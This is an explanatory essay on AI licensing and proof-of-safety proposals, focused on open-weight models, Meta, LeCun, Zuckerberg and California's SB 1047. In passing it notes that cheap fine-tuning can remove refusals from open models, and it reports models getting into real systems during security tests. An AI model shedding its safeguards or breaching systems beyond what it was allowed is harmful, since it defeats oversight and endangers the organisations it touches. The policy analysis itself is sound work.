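# Meta and open-weight developers on proof-of-safety requirements and licensing for AI

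## What would developers have to prove, and why do open weights make it harder?

A trained AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is largely a very big file of numbers called weights or parameters. Some developers keep this file on their own servers and sell access to the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to it. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, even if the training data and code stay private. Meta, the owner of Facebook, began publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their most capable models closed.

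Since that year, lawmakers and researchers have proposed various rules for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Some would require developers to get a licence, or to show that a model is safe, before training or releasing it. Meta, its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and many open-source developers and academics have opposed such rules. How strong their objections are depends a good deal on the rule.

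### The proposals of 2023

Licensing got its most prominent hearing on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He was more tentative in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements". Registration is much lighter than licensing, since a developer only has to notify the government. Senators from both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Altman's enthusiasm later faded, and by May 2025 he was asking the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported.

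Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the fuller version in July 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They described two possible licences. A licence to deploy would work somewhat like drug approval, with the developer showing that it had met a set of safety standards before deploying the model. A licence to develop would come earlier, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. They reserved both for the highest-risk activities and warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also suggested withholding potentially dangerous capabilities from open release "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible".

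Anderljung and colleagues also conceded that regulation can strengthen the firms already in the market, and that regulators who know less than the industry they oversee are prone to regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to serve themselves. Opponents have pressed both points ever since. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, thought these dangers were reason enough to reject licensing. In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), he called a licence "an act of exclusion" and recalled how radio spectrum licences had come to protect the businesses that held them. He also expected "pirate AI", in which people would modify free models without permission, much as pirate stations broadcast without an FCC licence. He still wanted safety standards and a dedicated agency, but no licence.

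### Three kinds of rule

Under licensing, a developer must get a public authority's permission before training or releasing a model. What the developer has to prove depends on the conditions of the licence. A licence may require only that the company ran certain tests and secured its servers, in which case it can be granted without anyone having concluded that the model is safe. When the evidence is unclear, an official decides whether to grant the licence.

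A proof-of-safety requirement makes a developer show that a model is acceptably safe before training, scaling or releasing it. This doesn't require a licensing office, since a law could let developers certify their own models and penalize them if the certification turns out to be unsound. Unclear evidence counts against release. The difficulty of meeting the requirement depends largely on what "acceptably" means. A coalition that opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, complained in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. No maker of a general-purpose tool could guarantee that, but it is sometimes feasible to show that a risk is low.

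A capability trigger reverses the burden of proof. Extra duties begin only when tests show that a model has a specified dangerous capability, so the developer can go ahead if the evidence is unclear. But if the duties begin as soon as the developer *cannot rule out* the capability, the trigger is in effect a proof-of-safety requirement.

The federal proposals of 2026 take different approaches. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines a duty of care for AI companies with a government power to block releases. Under the milder draft Great American AI Act, large developers would write and publish their own risk thresholds and safeguards, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum). Anthropic has circulated a draft that would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more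 than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The government would have to prove the danger. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the draft arguably makes a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law.

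### An inconclusive test

The same evidence can lead to very different outcomes depending on the rule, as an invented example shows. A company tests how much uplift its model gives in biology, meaning the added ability it gives someone attempting a harmful task. The company recruits 80 novices for a harmless laboratory-planning exercise that stands in for a dangerous one. Of the 40 given the internet and the model, 12 succeed, compared with 8 of the 40 given the internet alone.

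The success rates are 30% and 20%, a difference of 10 percentage points. But the groups are so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −9 to +29 points, so the model may not help or may more than double a novice's chances. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five points would take about 570 people in each group, which is one reason to expect inconclusive results fairly often.

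Suppose the law treats an uplift of 15 points as dangerous, and the company first offers the model through its own service. Under a capability trigger, it can start selling at once, because no test has shown an uplift that large. Under a proof-of-safety requirement, the trial alone is not enough, but the company can also point out that it has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, and can close the accounts of people who probe for weapons advice. In 2023, Altman described OpenAI doing much the same, with automated detection backed by human reviewers. The company can argue that the *service* is safe whatever the bare model could do, and it may well succeed. A licensing authority has more room for compromise, because it could allow a limited launch, ask for a larger trial and revoke the licence if the results are bad.

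Six months later the company wants to publish the weights.

### What changes when the weights are public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes several properties that distinguish open models, three of which directly affect what a developer can prove.

First, nobody can recall an open-weight release. The developer can take down its download page, but existing copies keep working and users can pass them on. In February 2023, for example, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

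Second, users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means briefly training it further on a small set of examples. This can stop the model from refusing requests. Fine-tuning can be cheap. Stanford researchers, for example, spent less than $600 turning LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT. Customers can weaken closed models in a similar way when the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but the developer can stop selling it.

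Third, the developer cannot see what users do, because the model runs on machines the users own or rent. Companies that specialise in hosting open models are a partial exception, since they know which models their customers run and could cooperate on monitoring.

In the example, these properties take away most of the company's case. Under a proof-of-safety requirement, it can no longer rely on refusals, filters or closed accounts. That leaves it with an interval that reaches +29 points, and it must also account for whatever users might add by fine-tuning, so it cannot publish without better evidence. A capability trigger lets it publish the same day, but if a larger trial then finds an uplift of 20 points, the extra duties begin when nobody can carry them out. A licence also loses much of its force, because revoking it only stops new downloads from the company. All three rules can have these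 effects without mentioning open weights. Slater (2026) writes in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that proposals tend to assume one company controls distribution and can govern what happens downstream.

Some researchers therefore favor opening models in steps. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of access based on demonstrated safety and context. According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed moving from a monitored API to full release only as the evidence supports it. Under this approach, the company in the example would run the larger trial while it could still withdraw the model.

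### The case for publishing anyway

In July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many others signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open models. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories think the benefits, including those for safety, outweigh these drawbacks.

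One of these benefits is outside scrutiny. Researchers who hold the weights can look for flaws that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. They can also repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Some studies need a model without safety filters, for instance to simulate how people talk online. But as Kapoor and colleagues note, tracing where a model's biases come from requires the training data as well as the weights, and few developers of open models publish that data.

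The second benefit is lower cost. They estimate that the computing needed to train Meta's Llama 2 models would cost around $6 million in early 2024 prices. A university department or small firm avoids that expense by downloading the trained models. A hospital or bank can also adapt a model on its own machines without sending confidential records to a supplier. This overlaps with the third benefit, independence from a few suppliers. A customer who has a copy keeps it even if the seller raises prices or changes what the model will refuse. Open weights do much less to reduce concentration in the supply of chips and computing.

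Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with the letter on access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he rejected a ban and asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disputed the idea that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that in biology, a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while defence against it would take years. The letter offers no evidence on that point, and examining the weights would not settle it.

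### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A model may help an attacker no more than a search engine does. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools, including other models, already make possible. An analyst using their method first identifies the threat and the likely attacker, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, and assesses how easily new defences could counter the addition and what remains uncertain.

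They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own trial runs, they judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security holes automatically, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because users were fine-tuning open image models to depict particular individuals and the models could run on a phone. The first finding, from February 2024, is now dated. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that by July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability.

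The marginal risk of an open release depends heavily on what it is compared with. The hypothetical company's release adds 10 points of uplift over web search, plus or minus 19. Compared with the company's own hosted service, it adds the uplift that the service's safeguards would have prevented, which is nearly all of it if the safeguards work and very little if users routinely get around them. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, the marginal risk is close to zero.

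That last baseline is the most lenient for developers, and it rises with each release. If five releases in a row each add 4 points to the one before, every one of them passes a 15-point limit, but together they add 20 points over web search. Because most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, an American developer can often say truthfully that its release changes little. A regulator who always accepts this argument never has grounds to object.

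Both camps care about marginal risk, but they disagree about what to do when nobody has measured it. Anderljung and colleagues, who proposed the licences, also wrote that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm. The six incomplete studies do not show that open models add risk or that they are safe. That lack of evidence is a reason to publish under a capability trigger but a reason to wait under a proof-of-safety requirement. The framework offers no way to choose between the two, and its creators say that it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

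### Who the opponents are

The marginal-risk paper came mainly from academics, but its 25 authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla AI. Hugging Face is a company that runs a widely used website for sharing models. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that trains open models, and Mozilla AI is a company owned by Mozilla, which is best known for the Firefox browser. Meta and Hugging Face also belong to the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, many of them universities.

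These groups hold different positions. Meta develops models, Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that build on them, and EleutherAI mostly wants to study them. In August 2024 Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told the senator behind SB 1047 that the bill would miss its goals and hinder innovation and investment. Six days later Mozilla (2024), writing jointly with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, supported the aim of responsible development and asked for changes to protect open-source work. Mozilla became more critical of the bill after the legislature passed it. LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025, objects to the principle of regulating AI research and development, not just to the drafting, and thinks governments should instead regulate what people do with AI.

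## Why do LeCun and Zuckerberg oppose government approval of AI models?

LeCun made his case to the Financial Times in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and has repeated most of it since. He argued that current AI is too weak to justify approval rules, and that rules should apply to products, not to research and development. He also argued that licensing protects established firms, some of which lobby for it, and that open platforms spread power and make AI safer. These four premises are largely independent, so LeCun could be wrong about one and right about the rest. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published his own argument in August 2026, which depends mostly on the idea that spreading power keeps people safe.

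### The weakness of current systems

LeCun compared regulating AI in 2023 to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*. He said that language models do not understand how the world works and cannot plan or really reason, and that nobody had yet built a system that learned as well as a cat. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reported that he had no doubt machines would one day surpass people in most areas. But he expected this to take several conceptual breakthroughs, and he saw no reason why intelligent machines would want to dominate anyone.

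Gizmodo objected that LeCun was ignoring harms that AI already caused, such as bias and disinformation. But he accepts regulation of products, which could address both. Misuse is a stronger objection to his position. A model can help a criminal without being as smart as a cat, because the criminal can supply the goal and much of the plan.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models can get without that help. Attacking one of its simulated corporate networks from start to finish takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, stalled at around step 11, although the network had no active defenders. This result gives some support to LeCun's view on planning. But AISI notes that in April 2026 two closed models made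 some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen.

In a later keynote at the UN's Open Source Week, which Belshaw (2026) published in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, LeCun still described language models as "not very smart", but made an exception for coding and mathematics. He said they can invent new things in those fields because a computer can check automatically whether a program or a theorem is correct. Hacking, one of the main dangers that approval rules target, falls under this exception because it is a coding task and a computer can check whether the attacker's program got in.

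The comparison with jets is also more about when to require government approval than whether to require it. Governments now require manufacturers to certify each type of airliner before it carries passengers, so someone who accepts the comparison still has to say when AI should face the same requirement.

### Products and research

In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Andrew Ng (2023), the computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes between technology and applications. His example of a technology is a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others build on. His examples of applications are a website that uses the model to offer a chat service and a medical device that uses it to interact with patients. He wants good rules for applications, and he praises the EU's AI Act for covering systems that sort job applications or predict crime. But he objects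 to its reporting requirements for companies that develop foundation models, including companies that release them openly.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, gives a fuller reason for regulating how models are used rather than the models themselves. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) compares a model to a computer or a pen, whose makers also cannot rule out misuse. He argues that a model only turns some numbers into other numbers until someone connects it to something, so he would regulate the connection. Under his proposal, anyone linking AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some links would need safety checks in advance. If benchtop DNA printers could produce a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers. He admits this would be a big job, but thinks restricting the world's computers would be a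 much bigger one.

Anderljung and colleagues had already given the best reply in their licensing proposal, where they argued that AI capabilities can be unpredictable, so rules that do not require testing before deployment may miss severe risks. Howard calls this a non sequitur, because a model cannot hurt anyone until someone uses it. His objection is less convincing for open weights, because after a company publishes them, there may be no website or device to regulate, and the person who builds the harmful application may be a criminal whom the authorities cannot find.

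Development can also cause harm. In the summer of 2026, models built by four American developers, Meta among them, got into real systems while undergoing security tests, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. A law that covered only products would not have applied to those tests.

Still, Howard is right that testing a model in isolation has limits. An article on the law and policy site Just Security compares AI review to drug approval but calls the analogy imperfect. Scientists can test a compound with a known formula, but a model's behavior depends on how people fine-tune it, what they ask it and which systems it connects to.

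LeCun still held his position in January 2026, when he told a British parliamentary group, "Do not regulate research and development," according to CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026). But he also told the group that AI needs regulation wherever its deployment may have a big impact on people's rights, which could cover many uses of AI.

### Who gains from a licence?

LeCun's best-known charge is that some people in AI want "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". In posts that The Decoder covered in *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, of massive corporate lobbying. Similarly, Ng thinks some companies exaggerate AI's risks to avoid competing with open source. Howard worries more about the licensing board. Newcomers would need its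 permission to build anything as good as the best existing models, which would make it "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

How much licensing favors large firms depends partly on what compliance costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that every developer must pay $2 million, whatever the size of its model. That is 20% of the cost of a $10 million training run but only 2% of a $100 million one. If the law exempted runs that cost less than $50 million, the developer of the $10 million run would not have to pay.

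| Cost of training run | Compliance cost, no threshold | Compliance cost, $50 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| $49 million | 4.1% | 0% |
| $50 million | 4% | 4% |
| $100 million | 2% | 2% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With the threshold, the small developer pays nothing and nobody pays more than 4%. The heaviest possible burden is the fixed cost divided by the threshold, so lawmakers could cap it at 1% by exempting everything under $200 million. A threshold does create a small cliff, because a developer that expands a $49 million run to $51 million pays $4 million for $2 million of extra training.

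The calculation leaves out delay, which may matter more. A start-up that spends $5 million a month and waits four months for a decision will spend $20 million while waiting, ten times the compliance cost. A large company can cover its spending with revenue from existing products. The threshold helps only the start-ups below it, and it will exempt increasingly capable models unless lawmakers keep lowering it. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

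Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, objects to the threshold for a different reason. In his Brookings essay, he argues that licensing only the largest developers would give them a "golden ticket" and leave everyone else without standards. He instead wants an agency that sets standards for the effects of AI, whoever makes it. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that had to meet FCC criteria because it emitted a weak radio signal, though the FCC did not dictate its design. Such a standard can still require proof before sale, so Wheeler's position differs considerably from LeCun's. Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, which states that donations do not influence its authors' findings.

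Meta is itself an incumbent and could easily afford the $2 million. The Decoder suggested in 2023 that Meta might want its open models to become a kind of Android for AI, with the company making money from additional services. Mike Masnick agrees with Zuckerberg about open AI but doesn't trust him to deliver it. He argues in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) that Zuckerberg did more than anyone to replace the open web with closed social networks, and began warning about the dangers of concentrated power just as Meta fell behind in AI.

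OpenAI joined Meta in opposing SB 1047 in 2024, so its interests were also less simple than LeCun suggested. LeCun has kept his view since leaving Meta, which suggests he holds it sincerely, although his new company, AMI Labs, also favors open source. In any case, a company can have selfish reasons for opposing a rule that really would reduce competition.

### Open platforms and power

LeCun worries most about who controls information. At the UN he argued that people increasingly get information through AI assistants, that no assistant is unbiased, and that societies therefore need many different ones, just as they need a varied press. He thinks democracy and cultural diversity would suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies owned them all. He expects open platforms to win eventually, as open-source software replaced the proprietary systems that ran websites in the 1990s. Since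 leaving Meta, he has helped start Project Tapestry, in which institutions around the world would train a shared model by exchanging parameters while keeping their data to themselves.

Howard argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful, people with the full model will have a huge advantage over people who can use it only through a restricted service. Their rivals will try to catch up, either by training a model for $100 million or so or by bribery, blackmail and theft. Licensing would leave the technology to the rich and the unscrupulous. Strict enforcement would also require monitoring personal computers, because volunteers could pool their gaming hardware to train a model. Howard's argument gets stronger as AI improves, unlike LeCun's comparison with a cat, which gets weaker.

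However, people could have a varied supply of assistants without developers publishing every model. A government could license only the few models with dangerous capabilities. Publishing the most capable models also spreads their most dangerous abilities. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

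### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the United States came close to the kind of system LeCun had warned about, without passing a law. President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a chaotic ban on use by foreigners. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

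In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Think tanks on both the right (Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done*, 2026) and the left (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026) agree.

LeCun criticised the ban at a trade fair in Paris that month, comparing it to a ban on the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). At the UN, he likened limits on access to "medieval obscurantism". The printing press comparison works fairly well for models that mainly make information easier to find, but less well for a model that can carry out a cyberattack, because a book can only convey information.

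The episode is good evidence that officials can abuse power over model releases. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes it as the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact, and suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of Claude. But the episode does little to show that licensing protects incumbents, because Anthropic was an incumbent and had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The framework the administration completed in August also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it does not burden Meta's open releases.

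The framework's secrecy could still hurt newcomers, because a start-up cannot easily follow rules it has never seen. The administration has not published the framework, and Conner's open questions include which models it covers and who has access to it. A licensing law with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would avoid much of this problem.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety" instead of fixed procedures of that kind. He argues that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could be benevolent to everyone, and that the danger comes from one party having much more of it than the rest. He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would win in court even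 when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He therefore thinks the most dangerous scenario is leading labs keeping powerful models to themselves.

He proposes that labs give the government intermediate training checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) instead of seeking formal approval. They would also lend engineers to help find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before the model comes out. He rejects "a rigid process and review timeline that is followed in all cases", arguing that even a two-month lead is valuable and a month's delay could help China. He concedes that taking more time may be safer when American labs are further ahead.

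Early access would be useful, but it is much weaker than a proof-of-safety requirement. Officials could learn that a model was dangerous but have no power to stop its release, and later training might add abilities that the checkpoint lacked. Informal cooperation also lacks a fixed process, which gives officials more room to act arbitrarily, the same defect that critics saw in June.

Zuckerberg wants labs to keep reducing the risk of biological weapons and governments to control physical materials. He would adjust this strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. Waiting for such examples may be reasonable for a closed model, which its developer can change or withdraw. It is much riskier for the open-weight models that Meta plans to resume releasing under criteria that its board will approve.

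He also concedes that a balance of power depends on computing as well as access to models. He expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers. But he worries that a self-improving AI with a fraction of the world's computers could overpower everyone else, which publishing weights would not prevent.

### Attackers, defenders and open models

Zuckerberg argues that when everyone has strong tools, more people find and fix flaws. The claim that wide access favors defenders is easiest to check in cybersecurity, where both sides already use AI, and there is some evidence for it. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes how British officials used frontier models for a month to look for weaknesses across nine government organisations. They spent £13,000 on the models and fixed every critical weakness they found. By early November 2026, major technology companies were fixing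 hundreds of flaws in a single update, and experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) wrote in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were using software that was originally built for testing an organisation's own defences and lets AI models find and exploit weaknesses. The NCSC linked the attacks' low cost to the availability of this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models without permission.

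That counts only partly against Zuckerberg, because the NCSC's wording covers both open models and resold access to closed ones, so it does not show how many attacks needed open weights. The agency also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that the tools gave them no new capability, and that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. However, the speed, scale, persistence and price of attacks had changed, and an estimate of marginal risk based only on new capabilities would miss this.

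Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, has explained why equal access may not help both sides equally. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt has few consequences. A defender's AI works on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the company it was meant to protect, so a human has to weigh each action. Chismon expects attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term. Zuckerberg's prediction is mainly about the long term, when he expects AI to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, and nobody can test this prediction yet.

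On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. AISI's summer estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

Later that month Epoch AI reported that a newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so an attacker could learn about a flaw while users were still exposed. Here openness helped the attacker first, although Zuckerberg cites open-source software as proof that openness improves security.

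If a closed model gains a new hacking ability, the lag gives defenders who can use it roughly half a year before anyone can download a comparable model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that governments can no longer confine such abilities to well-meaning users, but half a year is long enough for several exercises like the British one. Defenders get that half-year only while the leading model is closed. If Meta published the weights of a frontier model, defenders would have only the time between the first shared checkpoint and the release.

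## What did opponents of SB 1047 say, and did the bill's text bear them out?

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. At the end of August it passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener and the legislature's committees rewrote the bill several times, so some complaints that were accurate about one draft were wrong about the next.

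### What the final bill required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), regulated "covered models", which until 2027 meant new models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would take over responsibility for it only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations that cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

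The bill tried to prevent "critical harm", a term that covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and other harms of similar gravity. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than covered models, which is a kind of marginal-risk test. A developer therefore could not defend itself by pointing out that a rival's covered model gave the same information.

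Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that described its tests. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year.

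The state's Attorney General could sue developers that broke these rules and seek damages and court orders. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could also reach 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

### Was it licensing or proof of safety?

The standard that developers had to meet became much weaker between February and August.

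| Version | Standard | Who received or issued the paperwork | Copies the developer had to be able to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or follow stricter duties | New state Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury | All copies in the custody or control of "a person" |
| June committee draft | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Frontier Model Division, plus an auditor's certificate before release from 2028 | The covered model, and derivatives the developer controls |
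| August | "Reasonable care" | Attorney General, plus a yearly audit from 2026 | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |

The February draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), came closest to a proof-of-safety requirement. A developer that could rule out dangerous capabilities, with a margin for error and for later modifications, could make a "positive safety determination" that exempted it from stricter duties. A developer that could not make the determination could still train and release its model if it followed those duties and no unreasonable risk remained. The Legislature later renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and softened the standard to "reasonable assurance".

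The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill created a catch-22 in which developers had to test a model to qualify for the exemption but could not train it until they qualified. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quoted this complaint and agreed that requiring an assessment of a model that did not exist yet was confusing. The committee removed the exemption. But the Chamber was wrong that the rule would have stopped training altogether, since developers could train a model under a safety protocol and apply for the exemption afterwards.

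The same committee denied that the bill created a licensing regime, and no draft required a government permit. But the committee's own June amendments came fairly close to licensing, because from 2028 they would have required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before anyone could release a covered model. The final bill kept the audits but let developers release models without waiting for an audit.

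The August text is best described as a duty of care. The company in the earlier example, whose trial with 80 novices was inconclusive, would have had to test and protect its model as a reasonable developer would, but not to prove that the model added less than 15 points of uplift. A court might well have found it careless, though, to publish the weights after such a small trial.

### The letters against the bill

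Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener in June 2024. He shared the goal of safe development but objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He said there were no established benchmarks for the safety tests the bill called for, and that the bill placed unrealistic obligations on open-source developers.

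On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz sent a longer legal attack, signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states and that existing law already prohibits bioweapons and large cyberattacks. He also expected lawyers to make developers list every conceivable risk in their certifications, which would make them less informative. This is plausible, and he cited research on financial disclosures that found something similar. His point about existing law is weaker, because those laws mainly punish the attacker and do little to make a developer test its model first.

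Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face were more constructive in their letter of 8 August. They welcomed the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, and asked for a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance" and limits on the state's power to change the thresholds. They also asked for a broader definition of open-source AI, because many developers release weights with some restrictions on use. By the time the bill reached Newsom, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would concentrate AI further in a few large companies and make it less safe.

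An *Open Letter* led by academics asked Newsom to veto the bill and listed 228 signatories by mid-September, though at least four people appear twice. The first three signatories were Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia of the University of California, Berkeley, and LeCun was number 208. Most of the others were founders, investors and engineers, including partners at Andreessen Horowitz and employees of Meta. The letter warned that the bill would stifle open-source development and discourage investment, but did not mention any of its provisions. The AI Alliance made much the same case in its own statement, adding that start-ups would come to rely more on proprietary systems.

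A coalition from across the political spectrum wrote to Newsom after the August amendments. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledges that supporters made the changes in good faith, but objects that the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse". This is LeCun's distinction between research and products, and no amendment could have met the objection without abandoning the bill's approach.

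### Responsibility for other people's changes

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared an open model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Wiener (2024) had answered similar complaints on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. Under SB 1047, he said, only the Attorney General could sue, and only if the developer had neglected safety and a catastrophe followed. He did not mention that the Attorney General could also sue over an imminent threat.

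The ransom note is a poor comparison because the bill concerned only mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and similar disasters. The August amendments also clarified that a developer was responsible only for harm that its model caused or "materially enabled". Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, gives the example of a criminal who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The original developer would not be liable in that case.

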